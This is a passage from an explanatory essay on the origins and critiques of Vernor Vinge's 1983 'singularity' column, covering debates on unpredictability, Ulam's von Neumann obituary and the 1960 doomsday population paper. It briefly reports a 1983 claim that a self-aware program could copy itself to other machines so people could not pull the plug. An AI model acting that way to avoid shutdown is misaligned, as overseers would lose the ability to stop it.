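Another magazine column from 1983 shows that Omni wasn't unusual in this. In September, the home computer magazine *COMPUTE!* devoted its beginners' page to artificial intelligence. In that column, *Machine Minds*, Mansfield (1983) asked who could be sure that a thinking computer would not cause "an explosion of pure intelligence" within hours of becoming self-aware. Mansfield argued that people couldn't just pull the plug, because such a mind would be software and might copy itself to other machines, and it might be as far above humans as humans are above fish. Mansfield's phrase is close to Good's "intelligence explosion" of 1965, but the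 column doesn't name Good or any other source, and refers only to "some experts" and "other respected scientists".

Mansfield's column ends with a short program called "The Learner" for readers to type in at home. It stores whatever facts the user enters and answers yes to a question only if the wording matches a stored fact exactly. If the user enters that a ball is round and then asks whether a ball is spherical, the program replies that it has not been taught that. The program made it very plain how far the machines of 1983 were from the predicted mind, and Vinge's page had nothing that did the same.

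### A large audience and a doubtful reputation

Omni gave Vinge far more readers than an academic journal would have. Its readers were used to taking the future seriously, and some of them were influential. Keyworth was advising the President when he wrote First Word, which suggests that at least some people took the column seriously. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the magazine changed how ordinary readers understood science and made celebrities of researchers who would otherwise have stayed unknown outside their fields.

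The opposite view is that the setting marked the idea as entertainment. ISFDB's *Omni Magazine*, an entry in a database of science-fiction publications, describes a "dual personality", with a high circulation and excellent fiction but also an eccentric reputation that came from UFOs and the paranormal. Amazing Stories' *Today's Favorite Magazine From The V1N1 Collection* complains that printing pseudoscience in a science magazine lends it "undue credibility". Vinge's essay risked losing credibility by the same association. Readers who had learned to discount the UFO column might also discount the page about superhuman minds, and a researcher who wanted to cite the idea would have had to cite a magazine that also covered alien visitors.

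Both views are partly right, but Omni's reputation probably mattered less than the column's lack of material to build on. Vinge's prediction would have been just as hard to test or extend in a more respectable publication.

The word "cyberspace" first appeared in print in Omni in July 1982, six months before Vinge's column, in William Gibson's story "Burning Chrome", which began on page 72, as xirdalium's *omni collection online* shows. Omni was also almost certainly the first popular magazine to print "nanotechnology", on its cover for November 1986, according to SF Encyclopedia. The editors were clearly good at finding new words early. But "cyberspace" became famous through Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), much as "the singularity" did through Vinge's 1993 paper. A monthly magazine leaves the newsstand after a few weeks, whereas a novel can stay in print for decades, and anyone with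 an internet connection could read the 1993 paper for free. That paper was also longer and better argued than the column, and Vinge presented it at a symposium sponsored by NASA, so its success can't show how much appearing alongside UFO coverage had hurt him ten years before.

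## The claim that the world would pass beyond human understanding

Vinge's boldest claim in the column is that once greater minds exist, the world "will pass far beyond our understanding". He gives no reason for it in the passage that people quote, but he gave one in the 2001 Locus interview that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints: the "creative impetus would not be from us". Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

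1. Anyone who can predict what a mind will do must be at least as able as that mind.
2. Greater minds will be abler than people.
3. So people can't predict what greater minds will do.
4. Once they exist, greater minds will drive events.
5. So people can't predict events.

In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, explained the first step with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player can't always know where it will move.

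This proof is sound, but it shows only that a weaker player can't predict every move in advance and in the time available. The player may still guess many of the moves, work out over a weekend what Deep Blue found in three minutes, or see the point of a move only when the trap closes ten moves later. In the last case the player understands a move without having predicted it, which matters because the column is about losing understanding. People can also predict things without understanding them, as Babylonian astronomers did when they used old records to predict eclipses, with no known theory of what caused them.

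The philosopher Karl Popper had similarly argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of ordinary human history. His reasoning was that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and nobody can predict today what people will first discover tomorrow, because then they would have discovered it today. If Popper is right, the year 2083 was already unpredictable in 1983, with or without superhuman minds.

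Hardly anyone in 1900 could have imagined the transistor, but once physicists had built one in 1947, they could explain it to any student willing to learn. Vinge, by contrast, has to claim that people could not follow an explanation of what greater minds do, even afterwards.

*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* applies Popper's distinction between technological prediction, which tells people what will happen if they take certain steps, and prophecy, which announces what is bound to happen. It places speculation about the singularity in a "border zone" between the two, because people treat the event both as a product of human ingenuity and as proof of the permanent limits of human reason. In the column, Vinge likewise confidently forecasts a human achievement and says that forecasting ends when people achieve it.

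The most thorough early debate took place in 1998, when Hanson invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and a two-week argument on a mailing list followed. I. J. Good, Minsky and Moravec were invited but did not comment. In his replies, Vinge remarked that most people he talked to doubted that machines could ever equal a human mind. The commenters mostly accepted that machines could, and instead disputed the claim that the world would pass beyond human understanding.

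### The horizon and the centre of the black hole

Vinge's black hole comparison mixes two kinds of failure. Reports stop at the horizon, while the theory stops at the singularity in the centre.

A horizon alone doesn't prevent prediction. Physicists can calculate that a person who fell into a non-rotating black hole with the mass of the Sun would reach the centre within about 15 millionths of a second of crossing the horizon. They can't check this figure against observations from inside, but general relativity describes the inside as well as the outside and breaks down only at the centre.

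No information reaches us from the future, just as none reaches an outside observer from behind a black hole's horizon. People still predict the next week fairly well because they have a workable theory of how events unfold. If greater minds make the future unpredictable, they must do so by breaking that theory. The theory here would be something like "people make history, and future people will want and fear roughly what people want and fear now". The argument therefore depends on a comparison with the centre of the black hole, where known physics breaks down, and this is the part Vinge names in the column.

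A theory that fails may be repairable. Vinge told the 1998 critics that he had in mind "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description is needed. Physicists hope to find one for the centres of black holes. Only the argument about abler minds, and not the comparison with black holes, could show that people couldn't find such a description for a world with greater minds in it, or couldn't understand it if they did.

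Black holes are also quite predictable from a distance. Astronomers can work out years ahead where the stars orbiting the one at the centre of the Milky Way will be, because its mass is nearly all they need to know about the black hole. Greater minds might similarly be predictable to people who know little about them.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Suppose a beginner with a chess rating of 1000 plays a champion rated 2800. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, the rating system's formula for the champion's average score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the gap between the ratings. Here d is 1,800, so the champion should average 0.99997, or lose one point in about 31,600 games. The formula isn't reliable for gaps this wide, but the champion would almost certainly win.

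Even if the beginner could guess the champion's next move one time in four, which is generous, the chance of guessing forty moves in a row would be 1 in 4^40, or about one in a million billion billion. So the beginner can be almost certain who will win, with no hope of predicting the game. Against a stronger champion, the moves would be even harder to guess and the result even more certain. Deep Blue's programmers were in much the same position. They couldn't have found its moves themselves, but they had good reason to expect strong ones.

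This refutes the third step of the argument if "what greater minds will do" includes what they will bring about. But it helps a forecaster only in certain conditions. The beginner knows that the champion wants to win, that both players must follow the rules, and that one is far stronger. If two champions play each other, the beginner can't predict the winner. If the champion is playing his six-year-old niece, he may be trying to lose. A world with greater minds could contain several that were about equally matched and whose purposes nobody knew.

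Nick Bostrom thought people could know what the greater minds would want. In his comment for Hanson, he pointed out that people will build these minds, or become them, and so should be able to influence what they value. A very able mind would then make the world fit its values. On this view, a forecaster should study what the people likely to build such minds want. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could produce a mind with values nobody intended, so his method of forecasting depends on how well the builders control what they build. He also admitted that knowing a mind's goal may not be enough to predict the result. Someone could be sure that the greater minds wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible and still have no idea what such a universe would look like.

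Bostrom's other objection was practical. If people can know nothing about the world after the singularity, they can't tell which of their present actions would make it better or worse, so they have no reason to try to improve it. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" for many intelligent people, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it to shut down discussion. Vinge didn't quite do that, but he agreed that speculating about superhuman minds was worthwhile, and wrote that it would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came gradually. His answer is sensible but hard to reconcile with the strong claim, since speculation can save lives only if some of it has a chance of being right.

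### What would still constrain a greater mind

The physicist Michael Nielsen said in Hanson's discussion that a greater mind would still have to obey the laws of nature. For example, the nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so a message sent there in January 2100 couldn't get an answer before the middle of 2108, however intelligent the sender. In 1982, physicists used elementary facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Nielsen concluded that people can learn a good deal about the limits of future technology without knowing what the technology will be.

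Vinge recalled saying, or having a character say, that after the singularity any goal people could state and measure might be attainable. He agreed that Nielsen had found clear exceptions. The original remark was itself a sweeping forecast about the world after the singularity. But physical limits like the speed of light mostly rule things out, and they don't settle whether there will be any people in 2108.

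Economics may also make greater minds more predictable. A mind that has to pay for its electricity won't choose a chip that uses twice the power for the same result, however clever it is. Bostrom expected that if several independent minds competed, economic reasoning could be used to predict some of their behaviour. The philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence's effects would spread gradually, because it would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Vinge still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one. More's argument also weakens over time as greater minds come to need people less, and Vinge thought they would soon have an infrastructure of their own.

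Nielsen also questioned the fourth step, that greater minds will drive events. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman was cleverer than most politicians but never ran for president, and that humans are far more intelligent than bacteria but don't run the bacteria's affairs. Vinge liked the bacteria comparison, and suggested that the best place for a superhuman mind might be the surface of a neutron star, where it could process data faster. He added that second- and third-rate superhumans might unfortunately be stuck on Earth with humans.

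Humans are cleverer than bacteria but don't control them, so greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring control. The comparison is less comforting when people are in the position of the bacteria. Humans constantly change the lives of bacteria with antibiotics, sewers and refrigerators, usually without thinking about the bacteria at all. Greater minds could make human affairs unpredictable in the same way while pursuing unrelated goals.

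### Goldfish, butterflies and Socrates

Vinge had compared people hearing a greater mind explain itself to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly, whereas people have general language and a fairly developed science of minds. People should therefore be able to follow an account of a greater mind, at least in outline and perhaps slowly. Similarly, a small computer can run any program that a large one can, if it has enough memory and time.

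"Enough time" could be longer than a lifetime. At ten seconds a line, one reader would need 317 years without a break to read an explanation of a billion lines. Ten thousand readers could divide it up and finish in twelve days, but each would have read only a ten-thousandth of it. Hanson thought this was no great difficulty, since groups already manage things that no single member could. But engineers can divide an airliner's design into parts for separate teams, and an idea that makes sense only as a whole would be harder to divide.

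Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the mailing-list debate, argued that people might be able to predict greater minds on the few matters that affect people, much as some animals do with humans. Butterflies don't understand what humans are doing, but they escape many people who try to catch them because they fly away from large moving animals. Lice and cockroaches also do well around humans.

A simple model can fail without warning. A goldfish may learn that food arrives when a person comes to the tank. It will be right every day until the person comes to drain the tank before moving house. The fish can't foresee this from its past success because it has no way of considering a house move.

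According to io9's *Can You Still Write Science Fiction Set In The Future?*, people often say that Socrates could visit Worldcon, the annual science-fiction convention, and more or less understand it, while a goldfish could not. In this comparison, a present-day human after the singularity would be like the goldfish. The novelist Jo Walton called the example loaded because Socrates was exceptional, and a random Greek of his time might have been lost. Walton is right that understanding varies among people as well as between species, so a few people might be able to follow the future even if most could not. The column's phrase "our understanding" does not account for this difference.

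Vinge replied to Hanson that he had no "killer argument", only an opposing intuition. Over the previous five or ten years, though, he had come to find the level-headed view more plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person but have extraordinarily good intuition, supplied by an enormous amount of unconscious processing. Such a creature would be fairly easy to imagine, since people also rely on thinking they aren't aware of.

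Vinge separated a strong claim, that superhumans would be unknowable, from a mild one, that progress in their world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He leaned toward the strong claim but thought the mild one very credible. Hanson replied that it was hard to object much to the mild claim. He said Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally, though Vinge "for some reason" still liked the word.

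Vinge kept using the stronger version of the claim. He had told Kelly in 1995 that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", and in 2003, five years after the exchange with Hanson, he told Blaschke in an interview for Strange Horizons that the later world was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side". The column's wording, "far beyond our understanding", fits either version. The mild version is much easier to defend, but it doesn't support Vinge's comparison with the centre of a black hole, where nobody can calculate anything.

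### Whose understanding

If understanding can fail by degrees, the future may become gradually harder to understand, with no sharp boundary. In the mailing-list debate, Michael Lorrey suggested that people would become more intelligent as they approached the singularity, and so see further ahead. In the message den Otter (1998) quotes, Lorrey concludes: "The singularity is ALWAYS in the future. It will NEVER be reached."

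Lorrey's horizon resembles the one at sea, which moves away as a ship sails toward it and is farther off for someone higher up. It is about five kilometres away from two metres above the water, and about twenty from a 30-metre mast. A black hole's horizon doesn't retreat when a traveller approaches. Which comparison fits depends on whether people share in the growth of intelligence. Those who do can continue to see ahead, but those who don't may find that change comes too fast for them to foresee its dangers.

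In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher at the Australian National University, imagines a society of minds running as software on ever faster computers, with unchanged humans watching from outside. At first the outsiders can record what happens and replay it slowly. But if the insiders live a thousand times faster, after one year the outsiders will have watched only one of the insiders' thousand years. Eventually the recording equipment can't keep up, and the outsiders can measure only crude physical properties. Hutter expects the society to look to them like a black hole seen from a safe distance, an interesting physical phenomenon that nobody would connect with intelligence.

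Vinge supports this claim with an argument from data compression. A compression program shortens a file by removing its patterns. For example, 500 repetitions of "01" can be stored as "01, 500 times". If a pattern remained in the compressed version, the program could shorten it again, so perfectly compressed data has no patterns left and looks like random noise. An advanced society would have good reason to compress its information, which would then look like noise to outsiders.

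The argument works for messages an outsider can't decode, but much less well for actions. An outsider can see the effects of a factory, a rocket or a demand for electricity. In Hutter's other scenario, the software society expands by turning more and more matter into computers. Humans will soon be competing with it for resources, he writes, and will probably have no option but to flee. They would understand their own situation very well without understanding the society's thoughts.

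The insiders may notice nothing unusual if everything around them speeds up equally. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither insiders nor outsiders experience one. This partly supports Moravec, who had told Vinge that the change would be clear to anyone keeping pace with it.

People might join the insiders by connecting their brains to machines. Hutter thinks the artificial part would come to dominate until the biological brain was unnecessary. Vinge had told Kelly something similar, comparing a self to a thimble of indigo dye. The dye still colours the water when poured into a bathtub, but hardly anything of the original remains once it is diluted in a swimming pool and then the Atlantic. So a person might keep up with the world by growing into somebody else. The column doesn't address whether that would count as "our" understanding, which is a question about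 personal identity.

Because so much depends on the observer, some later writers dropped unknowability from the definition. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay separates three meanings of "singularity" that people tended to run together:

| Meaning | Central claim | Consequence for forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology improves faster and faster along regular curves | Forecasters can put dates on future advances |
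| Event horizon | Minds greater than human will shape the future | In the strong version, nobody can forecast what follows |
| Intelligence explosion | Greater minds will design still greater ones | None in particular |

Yudkowsky connects Vinge with the idea that the future becomes impossible to predict. This conflicts with the idea that progress follows a predictable curve, since nobody can plot a reliable curve through a region where prediction is impossible. In 1998 Bostrom had similarly separated very fast progress, superintelligence and unpredictability, and he regretted that people had made unpredictability part of the definition. The philosopher David Chalmers left it out. In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his work, he defines the singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence, as each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. The quoted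 passage of Vinge's column, by contrast, includes the unknowability but not the chain of improving machines.

### Why science-fiction writers felt it first

The only evidence Vinge gives for the claim in that passage is that the singularity "already haunts" a number of science-fiction writers. He meant writers of hard science fiction, who try to extrapolate a future from present knowledge. He expanded on this in 1993, in the paper that *What is the Singularity?* reprints. Writers had once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, he wrote, but now their "most diligent extrapolations" led to the unknowable in the near future, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". The 1983 column had put interstellar futures beyond what writers could realistically extrapolate, and by 1993 he thought even interplanetary empires were beyond it.

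Vinge's appeal to haunted science-fiction writers is weak evidence. He names no one in the quoted passage, and many writers were plainly not haunted. Isaac Asimov's *Foundation's Edge*, set many thousands of years ahead among recognisable humans, was a bestseller in 1982 and won the Hugo for best novel in 1983. The haunted writers also provide no independent support for the argument, since they felt blocked because they accepted it. Vinge came close to admitting this in a 2012 lecture, where he said that the singularity had affected science-fiction writers before any other profession, "whether or not the Singularity actually happens".

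John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, had rejected Vinge's attempt at a story about a superintelligent human with the words "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Campbell was talking about fiction. A novelist has to give characters things to say and make readers care about them, and both are hard if a character is cleverer than the author and the readers. Authors can partly get around this limit. They can spend a month on a remark that a character makes in a second, and the writer of a detective story knows the murderer before the detective starts work. These tricks make a character look quick and well informed, but they can't supply an idea the author is unable to have.

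A forecaster, unlike a novelist, doesn't need characters. "In 2150 machines will use most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth" is a forecast, good or bad, but it isn't a story. Novelists also write good stories about futures that nobody expects. A future can therefore be easy to forecast and impossible to set a story in, or the other way round, so the trouble novelists have writing about a future is poor evidence that it can't be forecast.

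Vinge moves from forecasting to fiction in consecutive sentences of the column. He says the singularity makes "realistic extrapolation" impossible, then asks what a writer needs if the world is to remain "intelligible", presumably to readers. An example he added in *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY* is purely about entertainment. He had heard that comic-book writers worried about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

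Hard science fiction is a better test of forecasting than comics because its writers try to get the science right, but their record isn't encouraging. In *Terrible Angels* (2012), the critic and novelist Damien Broderick recalls that G. Harry Stine complained in both 1961 and 1985 that science fiction was too conservative. Broderick calls Stine's own projections wildly optimistic and wrong. When Broderick asked about them in 1996, Stine replied that science fiction was "STILL too conservative". His extrapolations had failed for ordinary reasons, since there were no greater-than-human minds to make the future unpredictable.

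Broderick nevertheless takes the difficulty seriously. He pictures technological progress as a series of S-curves, each taking over as the previous one flattens out and climbing faster than it did. If that continued, a writer would have no pattern to reason from. Broderick describes what would be left as "Merely—opacity". Yet much of his paper is about writers who imagined such futures in detail, though they may well have got them wrong.

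The claim did discourage some writers. Reason's *Superhuman Imagination* reports that many leading authors became unwilling to speculate more than twenty years ahead, though their predecessors had gone tens of thousands. Others resented the idea. *The Punchbowl and the Fishbowl* finds that most contemporary science-fiction writers credit Vinge with an important idea and share his unease. It also reports that Charles Stross, one of the best known, called the idea "this enormous turd". Walton told the Worldcon panel that the singularity wasn't going to happen, and worried that belief in it was spoiling stories about the future. She thought Vinge had written excellent fiction within the constraint, much as people write good sonnets, "but a sonnet is not the only poem you would want to write." Vinge, however, had presented the constraint as a fact about the world that writers had to face.

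### Why a story would need a nuclear war

The remark about nuclear war follows from the same reasoning, since only a setback to progress could keep greater minds out of a story set more than a century ahead. The Historical Dictionary prints the sentence as saying that a writer needs a war "and progress enough so that the world remains intelligible". That makes little sense, because progress is what would make the world unintelligible, and Vinge probably wrote that the war was to slow progress enough. Either way, he treats a nuclear war as the assumption that keeps the future familiar, whereas a reader in 1983 would more naturally have thought of it as the end of the familiar world.

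The war would have to be extremely destructive. Suppose that without one, the world would pass beyond human understanding in 2083. A war that set progress back thirty years would delay this only until 2113. For a story set in 2283, the delay has to be two hundred years, so the survivors must lose their factories and most of the knowledge and organisation needed to rebuild them. They must also fail to recover for generations, yet remain civilised enough to travel between the stars if the writer wants an interstellar future.

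By 1998 Vinge doubted that a war would prevent the singularity. Anders Sandberg, another of Hanson's commentators, had argued that even a global disaster would probably set technology back only temporarily. Vinge agreed that such destruction "would probably have little effect" on technical progress, though he still thought wars between great powers very plausible. He was more afraid of an arms race in which two states each believed that the first to build a superhuman mind would win outright, since the threat of war would then bring the singularity closer.

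Vinge had by then found another way to keep the far future intelligible in his fiction. He set several stories in a galaxy divided into zones with different physical laws. In the "Slow Zone", where humans come from, technical progress levels off after a few hundred years, and people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams".

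## Von Neumann's earlier "singularity" and the question of who was first

A mathematics journal printed the word "singularity" for a break in human history in 1958, 25 years before Vinge's column. The word appeared in an obituary of John von Neumann, who founded game theory, helped design early electronic computers, and died in February 1957 at the age of 53. Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote the obituary and had known von Neumann for 25 years. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958) is mostly about mathematics but begins with several pages of personal memories.

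### What Ulam reported

In these pages Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that people might stop valuing abstract science because "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". He then recalls a conversation about how the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live made it look as if humanity was nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam then turns to von Neumann's sense of humour.

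Ulam puts the worry about science in quotation marks but not the sentence about the singularity, so that sentence is his paraphrase. The obituary gives no other details of the conversation, including when or where it took place or which of them used the word. Vinge wrote in 1993 that "Von Neumann even uses the term singularity", which is a firmer claim than the obituary supports, since Ulam could have supplied the word himself in his summary.

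Ulam at least worded the singularity sentence deliberately. Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), an exchange of letters in the archives of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, includes his first draft. He sent it on 30 December 1957 to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the institute's director, warning that it was "written in haste". Oppenheimer replied, "I would not change a word." Ulam made quite a few changes before the journal received the final version in February, but he left the singularity sentence as it was.

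### What makes a singularity "essential"

"Essential singularity" is a technical term in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. These numbers have the form x + iy, where i is the square root of −1, and they fill a plane, so a variable z can approach a point from any direction. When a function misbehaves at a single point, mathematicians ask what happens nearby:

- The function sin(z)/z has no value at z = 0, where it would be 0 divided by 0. But it approaches 1 from every direction, so defining it as 1 there repairs the gap. Mathematicians call this a removable singularity.
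- The function 1/z grows without limit as z approaches 0 from any direction. This is a pole.
- The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at 0, because its behaviour depends on the direction. It is about 22,000 at z = 0.1 and about 0.000045 at z = −0.1. Closer in, at 0.01 and −0.01, it is about 10^43 and 10^−44. Along the imaginary axis its size stays at exactly 1 while its value circles faster and faster.

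The French mathematician Émile Picard proved that in any region around an essential singularity, however small, a function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception. For e^(1/z) the exception is zero.

Ulam and his readers certainly knew this meaning. He writes that von Neumann liked to comment on history "with a mathematician's formulation", and that his knowledge of the past shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Ulam had called it "analytic prolongation" in the draft and changed it to the usual English term, so he took some care over technical language.

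But the technical meaning fits history badly. Time reaches a date from only one direction, so Picard's theorem has no counterpart in history. If progress were heading for infinity, a pole would be the natural comparison. Functions also continue beyond an essential singularity, as e^(1/z) does, with ordinary values on either side of zero. The end of human affairs would have been better described as a "natural boundary", the mathematical term for a line that no continuation can cross. Von Neumann or Ulam probably borrowed a familiar phrase because it sounded right, since "essential" also has the everyday meaning of "fundamental".

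### Faster progress or greater minds

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in his 1993 paper and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. In the 2001 Locus interview reprinted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said that von Neumann's idea "was not quite the same thing". Both thought the future would become unknowable, but for Vinge the fundamental reason was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human".

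The difference matters if technology keeps improving but nobody ever builds a greater mind. Ulam's sentence could still come true, because enough new technology might end human affairs as people know them, but by Vinge's definition there would be no singularity. In his 1993 paper, Vinge describes a future in which computer hardware becomes very powerful and then stops improving, because people can't automate the increasingly complicated work of designing it, and nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably remember the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Vinge compares this with a future predicted by the biologist Gunther Stent, and notes that Stent named transhuman intelligence as something that would upset his forecast.

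Vinge may have underestimated how close von Neumann's idea was to his own. According to Ulam, von Neumann spent his last years on a general theory of automata and organisms, which he left unfinished, and was interested in how the nervous system works. He could easily have talked about thinking machines in the same conversation. But Ulam also says that von Neumann thought a calamity extremely likely soon after the Second World War, so he may have had a catastrophe in mind. Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase isn't enough to settle this, and it supports about as much confidence as Vinge expressed with "it appears."

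Vinge also reads a little of his own view into the sentence. Ulam says that human affairs could not continue as they were, not that the future would be unknowable. People can sometimes foresee such a change quite well, as villagers do when their valley is about to be flooded for a reservoir.

Other writers soon blurred the distinction. The Historical Dictionary's next example after the column is from a 1989 *Analog* story by Marc Stiegler. A character credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", as if he were two people, and explains that the Singularity will come when "the rate of change of technology is very great" and the effort to keep up overwhelms people. This description is much closer to Ulam's sentence than to Vinge's column.

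### The day the population was to become infinite

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a paper published in *Science* in November 1960, gives an example of a singularity without greater minds. In it, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a simple curve to 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ, as Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*.

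Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, such as fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate more effectively against nature, so its growth rate rises with its size. They arrived at this formula:

N = 179 billion / T^0.99

Here N is the world population and T is the number of years left until 2026.87. At the start of 1960, T was 66.87, and 66.87^0.99 is about 64.1, so the formula gives 179 billion / 64.1, or about 2.8 billion people. The real figure was about 3.0 billion. Because the exponent is so close to 1, dividing 179 billion by the years remaining gives nearly the same answer. Under the formula, the population doubles each time about half the remaining time passes, and it becomes infinite when T reaches zero.

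The paper gives a margin of five and a half years on either side of the date, so the exact day, which is also von Foerster's 115th birthday, was a joke. But von Foerster and his coauthors took the curve seriously enough to argue for smaller families. They thought technology would keep feeding everyone, and that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

They also called the date an "interesting singularity". So by 1960 the word had appeared in a leading journal, in its strict mathematical sense, for a particular date in human history. The paper matches Ulam's sentence well, since both describe progress that speeds up until life can't go on as before. But the people on von Foerster's curve are no more intelligent than their ancestors, so the date is not a singularity by Vinge's definition.

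World population did not follow the curve:

| Start of year | Formula | Real population, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

For about three decades, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby, a professor of management at George Washington University, lists follow-up articles that include his own from 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday, though the margin had almost disappeared. On doomsday, 13 November 2026, there were about 8.3 billion people.

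*1960*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2019), points out that population growth began to slow in the 1960s, just after the paper appeared. The formula required growth of 3.7 per cent a year by 2000, but the real rate was about 1.3 per cent. Growth slowed mainly because people had fewer children, not because of hunger, so the model's lack of any limit on resources, which *End of the world in 2026?* gives as the reason for the failure, is not a good explanation. *End of the world in 2026?* also shows that a slightly different exponent fits the historical data reasonably well and moves doomsday to around 2100, so two thousand years of figures never fixed the date as firmly as the paper's title suggested.

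Vinge's singularity can have the same mathematics. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, starts with a quantity x whose growth rate depends on its own size:

dx/dt = x^(1 + 1/n)

If x starts at 1, it becomes infinite at t = n. With an exponent of 2, n is 1 and the singularity comes at t = 1. With an exponent of 1.1 it comes at t = 10, and with 1.01 at t = 100. An exponent of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, which never reaches a singularity. Von Foerster's formula solves the same equation with n = 0.99, apart from the choice of units. So whether a singularity is of Vinge's kind depends on what x measures and why it feeds its own growth, which the shape of the curve can't show.

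Alexander suggests a way to join the two. In von Foerster's model, more people make more progress possible, which supports more people. That loop broke when people stopped turning extra wealth into extra children. AI might restore it by letting people turn money into researchers. AIs with only human ability could do this if there were enough of them, so the result need not be a singularity in Vinge's sense.

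### Who was first

People give different answers about priority mostly because they are dating different things. Chalmers, in the 2010 paper that began his exchange with the commentators, writes that Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article. A footnote then concedes that Ulam describes a conversation using it "in a related way". Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, credit von Neumann with the word and trace the concept back to the French philosopher Condorcet in 1795. The evidence fits together better if the word, the idea and the combination have separate dates:

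| What was new | Earliest evidence here | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Singularity" for a break in human history | Ulam's obituary | 1958, reporting a conversation no later than early 1957 |
| Machines overtaking people | Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* | 1872 |
| The word for the arrival of greater minds, in speech | Vinge's memory of the AAAI panel | August 1982 |
| The same, in print | Vinge's column in *Omni* | January 1983 |
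| The full phrase "technological singularity", in print | The reference given by Lara and colleagues | 1988 |

The idea has no clear inventor. The SF Encyclopedia describes *Erewhon* as a "remarkable prophecy of Machine ascendancy", and by 1965 Good had made a careful argument about machines that design better machines. Chalmers finds an earlier chain of such machines in "The Last Evolution", a 1932 story by John W. Campbell, who later told Vinge that nobody could write a story about a superintelligent human.

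Vinge has a strong but narrow claim to being first, since his column is the earliest known text to use "singularity" for the change that follows the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The Historical Dictionary still has an open request for examples from before 1983, and an older use may yet turn up in a fanzine or a conference paper. The dictionary's definition also makes it harder to decide who was first. It begins with the point at which technology "radically transforms society" and only then narrows to machine intelligence, and Ulam's sentence arguably meets the broader part. An editor could reasonably leave Ulam's sentence out as a mathematical comparison rather than an established use of the word, but "a kind of singularity" in Vinge's column is also a comparison.

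Vinge may have been the first to add the black hole to the comparison. Stewart Brand, in *The Clock of the Long Now*, explains the centre of a black hole and then credits Vinge with applying the metaphor to human events. Ulam's obituary of von Neumann proves Brand wrong if he means singularities in general, but he may well be right if he means black holes, since Ulam's phrase comes from the mathematical theory of functions.

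The two dates for "technological singularity" don't necessarily conflict. Vinge remembered saying the phrase aloud on the 1982 panel, while Lara and colleagues give 1988 and cite a printed text, Vinge's introduction to his story "The Whirligig of Time" in the collection *Threats and Other Promises*. In the passage usually quoted from the column, Vinge wrote "a kind of singularity" and "this singularity", without "technological". He could therefore have said the full phrase in 1982 and not printed it until later. But 1988 is only the latest possible date for its first appearance in print. The places to check for an earlier use are the rest of the column and then Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, which is about people who missed the singularity.

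At least one reference work puts the column in the wrong decade. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* dates it to January 1993, two months before Vinge gave his paper at the NASA symposium. A reader who trusted that date would think the column was a preview of the paper and came after Stiegler's 1989 story, although the story names Vinge as the source of the idea.

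## What the column adds to Good's 1965 argument, and what it leaves out

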